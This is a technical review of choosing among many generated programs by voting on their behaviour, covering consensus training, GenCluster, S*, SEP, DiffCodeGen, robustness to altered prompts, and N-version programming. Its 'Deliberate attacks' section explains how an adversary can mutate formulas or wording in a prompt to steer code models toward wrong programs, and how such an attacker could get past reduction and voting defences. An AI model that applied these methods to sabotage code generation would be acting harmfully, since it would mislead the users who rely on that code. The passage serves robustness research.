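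They also tried training the model by reinforcement learning, using agreement among its own programs as the reward. A program scored 1 if its outputs matched the consensus and 0 otherwise, and training made rewarded programs more likely. The consensus was either the outputs of one selected program or the most common output on each input. The table gives the percentage of tasks solved.

| Model | Average sample | After voting | Ceiling of 64 programs |
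|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30.8 | 41.2 | 48.9 |
| One program as target, 32 programs per task | 34.4 | 38.9 | 44.2 |
| Most common outputs, 32 programs | 36.6 | 40.5 | 46.6 |
| One program as target, 128 programs | 36.9 | 40.5 | 45.0 |
| Most common outputs, 128 programs | 36.8 | 38.9 | 46.6 |

Training raised the average sample's score by up to six points, but it did not raise the score after voting, and the ceiling fell in all four runs. The model had learned to achieve in a single attempt part of the gain that voting already provided. On tasks held back from training, the average sample's score rose from 31.6% to at most 34.5%, a gain smaller than the standard error of about three points.

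Launer and colleagues attribute the lack of further progress to agreement on wrong programs. In mathematics, a wrong consensus does limited damage because most other wrong answers differ from it and still correctly receive no reward. Here, many programs shared the same wrong behaviour, so they were rewarded and the model became more likely to produce them.

### When correct programs are rare

Voting works less well when most programs are wrong. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) tested selection on the six problems of the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a contest for school students. Their system, GenCluster, sampled 5,000 programs for each of 39 subtasks from the open model gpt-oss-120b. It ran them on 100 generated inputs and grouped programs with identical outputs. The model then compared pairs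 of programs from different clusters, with ten comparisons per cluster, and GenCluster ranked the clusters by number of wins. Like a human contestant, it could submit up to 50 programs per problem.

| How the 50 submissions were chosen | Score, out of 600 |
|---|---|
| At random | 300.10 |
| From the largest clusters | 299.87 |
| From the clusters with the most common outputs | 314.22 |
| From the clusters with the most wins | 446.75 |

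The last score was enough for a gold medal. Selecting programs by cluster size alone did no better than chance, which Samadi and colleagues attribute to how rarely the model solves such problems. Clustering still helped because it reduced thousands of programs to a list of distinct behaviours for the model to judge.

On LiveCodeBench, by contrast, Launer and colleagues found that functional majority voting matched or beat GenCluster without using a model to judge the programs. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the average sample solved 37.7% of the problems and GenCluster solved 52.7%. Agreement seems to be a good guide when the correct behaviour is common in the pool of samples, and a judge can help when it isn't.

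### Gains that depend on known answers

Some systems combine agreement with tests whose correct outputs they know. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *S\**, sample 16 programs at a temperature of 0.7 and let the model revise each one up to twice, using the results of the few public tests that come with a contest problem. Their system, S\*, then clusters the programs by behaviour. For each pair of clusters, a model writes inputs meant to separate the two programs, sees what both return, and picks the better one. These are some of the results on LiveCodeBench, in percentages of tasks solved:

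| Model | One program | Majority vote | S\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 40.5 | 54.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 47.4 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 46.6 | 61.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B | 69.1 | 75.8 | 85.7 |
| o1-mini | 76.5 | 81.6 | 85.3 |

The majority vote here returns a program from the largest behavioural cluster. It gained between 1.3 and 11.1 points over a single program for the 12 models in the study. This is better evidence for selection by agreement than the total gains from S\*, because much of the rest of S\*'s gain probably comes from the public tests. When He and colleagues ran S\* with 18 samples and no public tests, GPT-4o mini solved 47.7% of the tasks, about as many as with the majority vote.

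*Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* tests a method called SEP, which discards programs that fail the examples in the problem description, uses symbolic execution to group the rest by behavior, and returns one from the largest group. With ten programs per task and results averaged over seven models, SEP raised accuracy on HumanEval+ from 75.4% for the average sample to 82.6%, and on LiveCodeBench from 56.5% to 64.7%.

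Without the examples, SEP scored 4.4 points lower on HumanEval+ and 4.0 points lower on LiveCodeBench. Agreement therefore contributed only 2.8 of the 7.2 points gained on HumanEval+ and 4.2 of the 8.2 gained on LiveCodeBench. Without the examples, SEP would also have scored slightly below CodeT, which solved 79.3% and 61.1% with the same models.

The CoSPlay experiments by Hu and colleagues support the same conclusion. Across four contest benchmarks, an average of 19.0% of the programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct were correct. Choosing the program that passed the most generated tests, out of 16, raised accuracy to 22.1%, and adding clusters raised it to 24.4%. The full system, which also rewrites programs and tests, reached 33.2%.

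With the much larger DeepSeek-V3.2, the full system scored 2.5 points higher than test-based selection, on samples of 50 problems per benchmark. The entire gain came from CodeForces, the hardest benchmark, where accuracy rose from 39.3% to 50.0%. Accuracy on the other three benchmarks combined fell slightly.

### DiffCodeGen and its borrowed baselines

DiffCodeGen uses no public tests and no model to judge the programs. It samples 18 programs at a temperature of 0.7, fuzzes one of them for a minute to collect inputs, and clusters all 18. These are its results on two releases of LiveCodeBench, in percentages of tasks solved:

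| Model | Release 2, one program | DiffCodeGen | Release 5, one program | DiffCodeGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 47.4 | 54.4 | 44.6 | 46.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 64.6 | 73.2 | 59.8 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.5 | 91.2 | 82.5 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 40.9 | 54.4 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 29.4 | 38.9 | – | – |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 44.8 | 47.9 | – | – |

The gains for GPT-5 nano are notable because the model already solved more than 80% of the tasks. He and colleagues repeated the selection three times on release 5, and no model's score varied by more than a point. However, they report only one baseline run.

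The baselines for GPT-4o mini and the Qwen models are less reliable. They match the S\* figures to the decimal, so He and colleagues apparently took them from that study instead of averaging their own 18 samples. If so, the reported gains from selection also include the effects of any differences in prompt or software between the two studies.

At least one number in the DiffCodeGen comparison seems to have been copied incorrectly. The comparison lists 7.0% for one program from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, but that is the S\* figure for the 1.5-billion model. The correct entry is 18.4%, which reduces the apparent gain from 19.2 points to 7.8. For the 32-billion model, DiffCodeGen's 54.0% is above the 45.5% listed for majority voting, but below the 55.9% that the S\* study reports for majority voting with inputs from GPT-4o mini.

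He and colleagues also replaced the clustering with a model that scored each program from 1 to 10. For GPT-4.1 nano on release 5, this raised accuracy from 46.4% to 50.9%, with GPT-4.1 mini, a stronger model, as the judge. For GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, scoring did no better than clustering.

### Why more samples help less and less

Suppose a generator is right 80% of the time on 60 tasks, 30% of the time on 20 tasks and never on another 20, and its wrong programs for a task all behave alike. A single sample solves 54 of the 100 tasks on average. A majority vote among five programs solves 59.8 on average, and a vote among very many programs solves 60. Compared with a single sample, the very large vote gains 12 tasks where the generator is usually right and loses six where it is usually wrong.

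The ceiling rises with more samples because it needs only one correct program per task. It is already 76.6 tasks with five programs and approaches 80 with more. Additional samples therefore widen the gap between the number of tasks with a correct program in the pool and the number for which a vote can select one.

The averages for SEP follow this pattern:

| Programs per task | HumanEval+, selected | Ceiling | LiveCodeBench, selected | Ceiling |
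|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.8% | 85.3% | 63.3% | 67.5% |
| 10 | 82.6% | 87.3% | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| 20 | 82.7% | 88.7% | 66.2% | 73.0% |

DiffCodeGen's gains also flattened as it used more programs. With GPT-4.1 nano, it solved 47.4% of release 2 with one program, 51.9% with four, 53.8% with eight and 54.4% with 18, so going from one program to four gave nearly two-thirds of the total gain.

### Temperature and thinking level

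Greedy decoding's wins on MBPP+ suggest that a temperature of 0.8 was too high for voting on some of those tasks. Jiang and colleagues tested voting only at this temperature, so their results do not show whether a lower one would have helped.

More thinking did not improve the vote. From the low to the high thinking level, SemanticVote's accuracy fell from 98.8% to 97.0% for 3.1 Pro on HumanEval+, a loss of three tasks, and from 95.2% to 91.0% for Flash on MBPP+. Jiang and colleagues suggest that longer thinking makes the programs more alike, so the vote has fewer behaviours to choose from. This cannot fully explain Flash's drop, because the accuracy of its first valid program also fell, from 95.5% to 92.9%.

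Only the vote that discards programs with errors clearly benefited. Its score for Flash on HumanEval+ rose from 64.6% to 76.2%, perhaps because fewer programs crashed on unusual inputs.

### What the extra programs cost

Selection can take little computation once the programs exist. With ten programs per task, SEP took about 21 minutes of processor time for all of HumanEval+ and 43 minutes for LiveCodeBench. Writing CodeT's tests for the same benchmarks took 3.1 and 11.4 hours on a high-end graphics processor. Over a full LiveCodeBench run with GPT-4o mini, DiffCodeGen took 22 minutes, including generation, and S\* without public tests took 9.9 hours. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the two methods used 1.1 million and 27.2 million input tokens, respectively.

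Other forms of selection can take as much compute as generation. GenCluster used about 7.3 billion tokens to write its programs and another 7.3 billion to rank them.

Selection by agreement can't avoid the expense of generating many programs. SemanticVote needs 50 per task, which Jiang and colleagues estimate at about 10,000 output tokens, while the request for inputs adds about 500. A user could often spend the same money better on a stronger model. On release 2 of LiveCodeBench, one program from GPT-4.1 mini solved 64.6% of the tasks, while 18 programs from GPT-4.1 nano with DiffCodeGen solved 54.4%. The single call to mini is the better choice unless it costs more than 18 times as much as a call to nano. Likewise, one program from the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model beat 18 from the 7-billion-parameter model by 44.8% to 38.9%.

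Voting makes more sense when no stronger model is available. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest 2026 model in these experiments, SemanticVote gained between zero and 1.8 points over the first valid program. Since that program already solved at least 95% of both benchmarks, the result is weak evidence of how much voting would help such a model on harder problems.

### Testing a claimed gain

A fair test gives every method the same budget, including the tokens for writing inputs, revising programs and judging them, and the time to run them. S\* can generate up to 48 programs per task (16 originals and two revisions of each), while the majority vote in the same table used 16. Part of the difference in their results could come from the extra attempts.

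All selection rules should choose from the same candidates, so that the comparison isolates the effect of the rule. The natural baseline is then the average accuracy of those candidates, which takes no extra work to measure. The comparison should also include greedy decoding and the first valid program, because a user could choose either instead of generating a pool of candidates.

The uncertainty should come from paired results. Suppose that two methods attempt the same 500 tasks and solve 60% and 63% of them. If the scores came from separate sets of tasks, the 95% interval for the difference would be 3 ± 6 points, which is compatible with no gain. But suppose the better method solves 30 tasks that the other misses and misses 15 that the other solves. With $b = 30$, $c = 15$ and $n = 500$, the standard error of the paired difference is

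$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{\sqrt{44.55}}{500} \approx 1.3 \text{ points}$$

The interval is now about 3 ± 2.6 points, which excludes zero, but it accounts only for variation in the choice of tasks. A new pool of programs could give a different result, so the whole experiment needs repeating with fresh samples.

Finally, the gain should be compared with the headroom, the distance between the baseline and the pool's ceiling:

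$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{selected} - \text{average sample}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{average sample}}$$

SEP recovered 60% of the headroom on HumanEval+ and 59% on LiveCodeBench, close to the 57% for functional majority voting, although the raw gains ranged from 7.2 to 10.4 points. This share is meaningful only if the headroom contains enough tasks. With Gemini 3.1 Pro at low thinking, choosing the first valid program solved three fewer HumanEval+ tasks than the ceiling. SemanticVote solved all three, recovering 100% of the headroom, but three tasks are far too few to show that its rule is better than another.

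## Consensus when the prompt itself has been altered

The gains in the previous section were measured on unaltered prompts. A real prompt may contain a typing error, a misleading name or a needlessly complicated formula, and the system has only that prompt to work from. Voting over many programs makes the outcome more stable, but it may select a behaviour that the unaltered prompt would rarely have produced.

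### One prompt or several

Suppose that 60% of the programs a model generates from a prompt are correct and 20% share the same mistake. The prompt is then altered but still asks for the same program, and now 35% of the programs are correct and 45% contain the mistake. Sampling more programs from the altered prompt makes a vote more likely to return the wrong behaviour, because the proportions in the sample tend to get closer to 35% and 45%.

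Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Sampling Diversity in Scaling LLM Inference*, prove that as the number of samples grows, the accuracy of a majority vote on a task approaches 1 if the correct answer is the most probable one, and 0 if some other answer is more probable.

Now suppose the system also has the original prompt and a third wording, which gives 55% correct programs and 25% with the same mistake. If it draws equally from all three, the shares are

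$$\text{correct} = \frac{0.60 + 0.35 + 0.55}{3} = 0.50 \qquad \text{mistake} = \frac{0.20 + 0.45 + 0.25}{3} = 0.30$$

and the correct behaviour leads again. The table gives the probability that a vote returns a correct program, if the remaining 20% of programs all behave differently from one another and the system breaks ties at random.

| Programs | Original prompt | Altered prompt | Three prompts mixed |
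|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 35% | 50% |
| 25 | 99% | 29% | 87% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 13% | 99% |
| 400 | over 99.9% | 1% | over 99.9% |

With only the altered prompt, a user would do better taking a single program than voting. Mixing the prompts fixes this, but it lowers accuracy when nothing was wrong with the user's prompt. With 25 programs, the mixture is right 87% of the time, compared with 99% for the original prompt alone.

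The mixture would do better if each wording led to a different mistake, because the wrong votes would then split. In the example, no single mistake would make up more than 15% of the pool.

*Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, calls this approach prompt ensembling. For an input $x$ and $K$ prompts, where $f_i(x)$ is the input written into prompt $i$, the probability of an answer $z$ is the average

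$$P(z \mid x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} P(z \mid f_i(x))$$

The survey found relatively little work applying this to generated text. For programs, a system can estimate the average by running the candidates from all the prompts and counting how many fall into each behavioural cluster.

### How much of the damage survives

The example above is generous, because the system had the original prompt. Normally it has to make its variants from the altered one. Suppose that a share $s$ of these variants keeps the damaging part and behaves like the altered prompt, while the rest behave like the original. The shares in the pool are then

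$$\text{correct} = 0.60 - 0.25s \qquad \text{mistake} = 0.20 + 0.25s$$

The correct behaviour leads as long as $s$ is below 0.8, so the damage has to disappear from only a little over one variant in five. If the damaged wording led to the mistake every time, the limit on $s$ would fall to 2/7, or about 29%. Smoothing, a defence in which a system changes the input at random many times and takes a vote, depends on the same condition.

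Whether a variant removes the damage depends on the kind of damage. *Improving Code LLM Robustness to Prompt Perturbations via Layer-Aware Model Editing* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which CodeLlama was prompted to compute 2 to the power of n, modulo p. It answered correctly with `pow(2, n, p)`, but wrote `(n * 2) % p` after two typing errors changed "modulo" to "mmodulo" and "numerics" to "numerixs".

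A paraphrase that corrects the spelling would probably remove the problem. A variant that only adds a greeting would leave it in place. (In this case, the worked examples in the prompt offer another way out. They give 3 as the result for n = 3 and p = 5, and the wrong program returns 1, so a system that ran the examples would reject it.)

Consensus cannot recover the correct program if every variant of the prompt keeps the part that causes the error. In the earlier example, GPT-4o misread the formula $x + b = a^b + b$, although it handled $x = a^b$ correctly. Paraphrases of the surrounding English would all copy the longer formula. If three such variants gave correct programs 35%, 38% and 33% of the time, and programs with the same mistake 45%, 42% and 47% of the time, the averages would be about 35% and 45%. More samples or more paraphrases of this kind would only make consensus more certain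 to select the wrong program.

Asking for different kinds of output may not help either. *Enhancing Large Language Models in Coding Through Multi-Perspective Self-Consistency* (2023) presents a method in which a model writes solutions, specifications and test cases, and the system checks for agreement within and between the three kinds. This can expose an error that occurs in only one of them. But if the model writes all three from the same altered prompt, it can misread the task in the same way each time.

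### Eighteen samples against eighteen wordings

To find out whether variants help, an experiment has to compare them with the same number of plain samples. CCTEST chose among completions for several variants, but its evaluation used a single completion per prompt as the baseline. He and colleagues made the equal comparison with DiffCodeGen. The tool took 18 programs either from one prompt or from 18 different wordings, with one program for each, and then ran and clustered them in the same way. These are the shares of LiveCodeBench tasks solved:

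| Release | Model | 18 samples of one prompt | 18 wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, mean of three runs | GPT-4.1 nano | 46.3% | 44.7% |
| 5, mean of three runs | GPT-4.1 mini | 65.4% | 64.0% |
| 5, mean of three runs | GPT-5 nano | 86.7% | 85.9% |
| 2, one run | GPT-4.1 nano | 54.4% | 53.6% |
| 2, one run | GPT-4.1 mini | 73.2% | 73.2% |
| 2, one run | GPT-5 nano | 91.2% | 91.4% |
| 2, one run | GPT-4o mini | 54.4% | 46.4% |
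| 2, one run | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 38.9% | 36.8% |
| 2, one run | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 47.9% | 49.1% |

On release 5, plain sampling led by 0.9 to 1.6 points. The lead is small but fairly consistent, since the two methods' scores across three runs overlapped only for GPT-4.1 mini. On release 2, the results are mixed. GPT-4o mini shows an eight-point gap, but it comes from one run, and the 54.4% figure may be a copying error because it is identical to GPT-4.1 nano's score.

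The different wordings also required more input tokens than repeating one prompt, which a server can process once and reuse. With Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, the totals were 6.9 million and 1.1 million.

The lack of benefit may be due to the kind of variant used. He and colleagues created variants with simple rules, such as replacing "write" with "compose", reversing the order of the sentences, or deleting commas. Six of the 17 edits they describe add something irrelevant, such as a farewell or a remark about ice cream. (The eighteenth prompt is apparently the original.) Another edit adds text suggesting that the task has several interpretations, which could change how the generator interprets it.

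Wang and colleagues separately tested the effect of irrelevant text by adding lines from a nonsense poem to the prompt. When GPT-4o mini wrote 100 programs per MBPP task, at least one was correct for 82.1% of tasks with the plain prompt, 81.6% with the poem added, and 89.9% with problem-solving instructions that varied from prompt to prompt. On HumanEval, rephrasing the task raised the share of tasks with at least one correct program among ten by 6.5% to 13.7% in relative terms, depending on the model.

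These gains are in the ceiling, the chance that at least one program is correct. The invented example shows why variety raises it. Three programs from the altered prompt all fail 27% of the time ($0.65^3$), while three programs, one from each prompt, all fail only 12% of the time ($0.40 \times 0.65 \times 0.45$). But variety alone does not make the correct behaviour the most common one. When Wang and colleagues applied majority voting to mathematics problems, their varied prompts gave no consistent improvement over plain sampling. They did not test voting on programs.

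Outside code generation, varying the prompt has worked better than repeating it. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) compares 12 different prompts for checking a proof with 12 repetitions of the best single prompt. The different prompts were more accurate and more consistent, even though the repeated prompt had the advantage of a voting threshold chosen after the results were known. But each of the different prompts directs the model to a particular aspect of the proof, which is guidance that a paraphrase does not add.

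In *Efficient Test-Time Scaling for Small Vision-Language Models* (2025), small models answered questions about images. Voting worked better when the answers came from greedy decoding on slightly altered inputs than when they were sampled from one input at a higher temperature. The largest gains came on two datasets where temperature sampling had failed, so part of the result is due to how poorly the alternative performed.

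For code, paraphrased prompts have worked better for finding faults than for choosing programs. In Wang and Zhu's metamorphic prompt testing, paraphrases exposed slightly more wrong programs than repetitions of the original prompt did. When a paraphrase leads to a different program, the difference helps testing by signalling a possible fault, but in a vote that program may count against the correct behaviour.

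Akhond and Uddin report that their system, which generates code from checked rewrites of a task description, improved accuracy by up to 17%. Their models included GPT-4o and Qwen3-Coder. The figure alone does not show whether the gain came from clearer wording, additional attempts, or both.

None of these experiments shows whether voting over variants can make up for damage to a prompt. He and colleagues started from intact benchmark prompts, so their rewordings could only be as good as the original or worse. A direct test would first alter the prompt and withhold the original from the system. It would then compare programs sampled from the altered prompt with an equal number sampled from its variants, using the same selection rule. The newest code generator in the DiffCodeGen comparison is GPT-5 nano, from 2025, so the answer is even less certain for models released in 2026.

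### Reducing a formula first

A system can try to undo the alteration to a prompt instead of using voting to offset its effects. If every version of a formula reduced to the same text, the generator would receive the same prompt each time, and its outputs would vary only because of sampling.

Sarker and colleagues do this for prompts with mathematical formulas. They leave the English text alone and simplify the formula before sending the prompt to the generator. There are nine types of reduction for equations and seven for expressions. For an equation, the procedure has three steps:

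1. Move everything to the left side, so that the right side is zero.
2. Apply rules that cancel redundant operations, such as adding and subtracting the same number or multiplying both parts by the same factor.
3. Repeat step 2 until no rule applies.

The formula that GPT-4o misread reduces as follows:

$$x + b = a^b + b \;\Rightarrow\; x + b - a^b - b = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; x - a^b = 0$$

The superfluous $b$ is gone, but the model still has to isolate $x$ to recover the original $x = a^b$. Sarker and colleagues define a reduction as a change that never makes a formula longer, yet moving everything to the left adds a minus sign and a zero. The procedure therefore produces a standard form, which is not always the simplest one.

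On average, the share of altered prompts that led to a correct program rose from 54.05% to 74.42%. The gain ranged from 10.63 to 37.55 points across models and prompting methods. GPT-4o scored 2.73 points higher with the reduced prompts than with the original ones, and CodeLlama scored 5.1 points higher. Several other set-ups scored slightly lower than with the original formula. Even o4-mini, which lost little under the strongest attack, recovered that loss.

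These gains are large for a step that needs no extra model calls. Sarker and colleagues did not report a vote over their five programs per prompt, so it is unknown how much of the gain a vote would have achieved.

The test also favours the method because many of the reductions exactly reverse the mutations that produced the altered formulas. If a mutation adds a number to both sides, a reduction cancels it. Formulas written by users may differ in ways that the rules do not cover. For example, rules that only cancel terms would leave $x = a + b$ and $x = b + a$ as different texts. Cancelling a coefficient also requires it to be nonzero, as in the mutations described earlier. The method does nothing for a prompt without a formula.

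### Cleaning up words and code

Text and code have no comparable set of safe rules, so a system has to guess which parts of the input are wrong. *On-the-fly Improving Performance of Deep Code Models via Input Denoising* (Tian, 2023) presents CodeDenoise, which cleans code before a model processes it, without retraining the model. Methods for removing noise from images are of little use here because code consists of discrete symbols and must follow strict syntax. Tian reports that CodeDenoise was effective on 18 models, built from three pre-trained models and six datasets. These models make predictions about code, so the results provide little evidence about prompts written in words.

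In self-denoising, the code generation model first tries to recover the clean version of a natural-language prompt, then generates code from the result. Liu and colleagues compared a version that repeats the cleaning several times with their own method, CREME, which changes the model's weights instead of the prompt.

The two models tested, CodeLlama and Qwen2.5-Coder, are open and have about seven billion parameters each. In the table, "typing errors" means a missing letter together with a wrong key, and "prepositions" means a missing preposition. The scores are pass@1.

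| Model and benchmark | Alteration | Original prompt | Altered prompt | After self-denoising | After CREME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | Typing errors | 60.0% | 22.0% | 6.2% | 30.4% |
| CodeLlama, HumanEval | Prepositions | 58.3% | 15.0% | 11.3% | 28.7% |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | Typing errors | 68.8% | 20.8% | 3.3% | 34.0% |
| CodeLlama, MBPP | Prepositions | 71.0% | 19.0% | 6.0% | 33.1% |
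| Qwen, HumanEval | Typing errors | 73.9% | 30.0% | 1.4% | 42.2% |
| Qwen, HumanEval | Prepositions | 62.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% | 35.4% |
| Qwen, MBPP | Typing errors | 78.0% | 19.0% | 44.4% | 39.6% |
| Qwen, MBPP | Prepositions | 76.9% | 37.5% | 50.5% | 54.8% |

(The losses look severe because Liu and colleagues kept only tasks on which the alteration lowered the pass rate by at least 30 points.)

Self-denoising helped only Qwen on MBPP. It made results worse in the other six rows, and the average relative change was a loss of 25%. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. CodeLlama was not trained to follow instructions, so it was bad at revising prompts. HumanEval prompts are also longer, averaging 232 characters against 88 for MBPP, which gives the model more chances to change the meaning. Qwen's accuracy on HumanEval prompts with typing errors fell from 30.0% to 1.4%, which suggests that the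 rewriting often destroyed the task or its format. Both models are small, and a stronger one might clean prompts much better.

CREME needs one pair of prompts, an original and its altered version. It runs the altered prompt repeatedly, each time replacing the model's internal state at one layer with the state from the original prompt. It then adjusts a single weight matrix in the layer where this restores accuracy most, so that the altered prompt produces nearly the same internal state as the original. A second term in the training objective penalises changes to the model's state on the original prompt.

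CREME did better than the unedited model in every row. On average, it raised pass@1 on the altered prompts from 23% to 37%, recovering just under a third of the drop from 69% on the original prompts. Accuracy on unaltered prompts changed by no more than 1%. Some of the gain may be due to chance, because Liu and colleagues chose tasks on which the altered prompt had scored badly, and such scores tend to rise when measured again.

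CREME worked least well on rephrased sentences, where it recovered an average of 16% of the loss, compared with 30% over all 20 types of alteration. It also requires access to the model's weights, which users of a hosted model do not have. Those users can still vote over several programs or rewrite the prompt.

### Deliberate attacks

An attacker can search for the most harmful change to a prompt, whereas typing errors do damage only occasionally. Sarker and colleagues consider an attacker who cannot see inside the model but can alter the formula in a prompt without changing its meaning. They regard this as a risk for automated systems that pass prompts to a generator with little human oversight.

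The attacker favours the mutations that did the most harm in a trial run, so it needs fewer changes. On reasoning prompts, GPT-3.5's share of correct programs fell to 25% after four mutations chosen at random with the simplest procedure, but after only two chosen from the most harmful half. Three mutations from that half lowered the share to 10%.

The reduction step improved the results for every model tested against this attack. But the attacker chose the mutations without the reduction step in place and did not know the system would simplify the formulas. An attacker who knew could choose equivalent formulas that the rules fail to simplify, or leave the formula alone and change the English text instead. The measured protection is therefore at best an upper limit on the protection against such an attacker.

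Voting has a similar weakness, because an attacker only needs to make one wrong behaviour more common than the correct one. If the system votes over variants, the obvious target is whatever the variants have to copy unchanged, such as a formula, a function name or a worked example. In the invented example above, the attack succeeds if the damage survives in more than 80% of the variants. Choosing the variants at random makes each one harder to predict, but an attacker who can query the system often enough can learn which changes usually survive.

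An attacker can also target a model that cleans up prompts by looking for wording that it misinterprets. Liu and colleagues tested self-denoising and CREME on user errors such as typos and missing words, and He and colleagues tested DiffCodeGen on intact prompts with harmless edits. Neither experiment measures how well these methods withstand prompts designed to defeat them.

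## When most candidates share the same error

A wrong behaviour can become the most common one in a pool of candidates even without an attacker. Engineers encountered this problem in N-version programming, which involves writing the same software several times and taking a vote. Writing several versions was expensive, so the method was mostly limited to safety-critical systems. Language models have made extra versions cheap, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have started to experiment with them.

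*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of whether separately written versions of a program fail independently.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from a single specification. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were not allowed to discuss the project with one another. They debugged their programs with 15 sample data sets, and each program then had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them.

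Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Their oracle was a 28th program that had already been through several million tests. A version failed on an input if it crashed or if any of its 241 results differed from the oracle's.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, the average failure rate was 0.0007, and the worst was 0.009. Yet on some inputs, eight of the 27 failed together. If they had failed independently, the probability of eight or more failures on one input would have been at most

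$$\binom{27}{8} \times 0.0007^8 \approx 1.3 \times 10^{-19}$$

and the chance of seeing this even once in a million inputs would have been less than one in a trillion. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

Voting still helped. Groups of three versions had an average failure rate of 0.00004, about a seventeenth of the 0.0007 rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, the rate for groups of three would have been at most $3 \times 0.0007^2$, or about 0.0000015, which is some 27 times lower than the observed rate.

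Knight and Leveson suspected that people make the same mistakes because some parts of a problem are harder than others. Their questionnaire supported this, since the programmers gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts had caused the most difficulty.

They also criticised a way of testing without an oracle that closely resembles consistency testing. Some engineers had proposed running two versions on many inputs and accepting the output whenever the versions agreed. Two earlier experiments had used this method, which could not have detected an error that both versions shared.

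### The dispute over independence

The main critics were Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students. They argued that the experiment measured the casual work of students and revealed little about the method. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process with rules that isolate the teams from one another and explicitly require diversity. The critics also cited a UCLA experiment with six programs in six languages, where the 82 faults removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

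In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the number of identical faults does not show how often programs fail together. In their own experiment, many of the faults that caused joint failures seemed unrelated and were sometimes in different parts of the programs. They found no evidence that the UCLA team had tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics did test for it, using 20 programs and a method similar to UCLA's, and also rejected independence.

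This evidence supports Knight and Leveson's side of the argument about independence. Their experiment covered only one problem, and they limited their claims to it. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, go further and argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that must almost never fail.

Knight and Leveson counted a three-version system as failed whenever two versions failed, even if their wrong outputs differed. A critic objected that a vote returns a wrong result only if the wrong outputs match. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that returns no result has also failed. That is true of a missile interceptor, but the objection matters more for code generation, where the system can decline to answer. Wrong programs therefore do much less harm when their outputs differ than when they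 match.

### The condition for a correct vote

As noted earlier, a vote over many samples returns the most probable behaviour. If the correct behaviour has probability $p_0$ and the wrong ones have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, the vote is right in the long run only if

$$p_0 > p_j \quad \text{for every wrong behaviour } j$$

A vote can select the correct behaviour even when fewer than half of the programs have it. Suppose a generator is correct 40% of the time and produces each of six wrong behaviours 10% of the time. The correct behaviour then leads each wrong one by 30 percentage points, and a vote among 100 programs returns it more than 99.9% of the time.

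Now suppose the generator is still correct 40% of the time, but it produces one particular wrong behaviour 45% of the time, and the other 15% of programs all behave differently from one another. A vote among 100 programs is right only about 29% of the time, and a vote among 1,000 about 4%.

Both generators have the same pass@1, so that score cannot show which of them a vote would help. The amount of disagreement is misleading too. Two programs from the first generator differ 78% of the time, and two from the second only 64% of the time, so the pool with the more dangerous error looks more consistent. (The earlier formula $2E(1-E)$ describes the extreme case, in which all wrong programs behave alike.)

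The size of the lead determines how many samples a vote needs. Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a bound for $M$ possible behaviours when the correct one leads every other by at least $\theta$:

$$P(\text{vote correct}) \geq 1 - (M-1)\,e^{-n\theta^2/2}$$

With seven behaviours and a lead of 0.30, the bound guarantees 99% accuracy from 143 samples. With a lead of 0.05, it requires about 5,100. The bound is conservative, so far fewer samples are usually enough, but confirming a narrow lead still takes many.

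In practice, the most common behaviour among the candidates is sometimes wrong. SemanticVote's selection failures often recurred on the same problems. Training on consensus made single programs more accurate but did not raise the model's performance ceiling. Launer and colleagues attribute the unchanged ceiling to agreement on wrong solutions.

### Why the same mistake recurs

A common cause of shared errors is a misreading of the task. If a description refers to "even positions" without specifying whether counting starts at zero or one, most candidates may count from the same wrong number. Someone can check for this by working out expected outputs from the description, or from what the user needs, without looking at the generated programs. Tests written by the same model are weaker evidence because they may contain the same misreading.

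A task can also resemble a well-known problem but differ in one detail. For example, a prompt might ask for a program that merges overlapping meetings but keeps meetings separate if they only touch, such as 9–10 and 10–11. The textbook version merges touching intervals, so a generator may write `start <= end` where this task needs `start < end`. If the specification states the unusual rule precisely, a tester can check each program against it, in this case by confirming that the program returns the input [[9, 10], [10, 11]] unchanged.

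Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, found shared habits of this kind in science questions. Four models from different developers gave the same answer to six of 198 questions, and all six answers were marked wrong. Two of them were right but were marked wrong because of their format. In another case, all four models reported an energy per mole, the usual convention in chemistry, when the expected answer was per gram.

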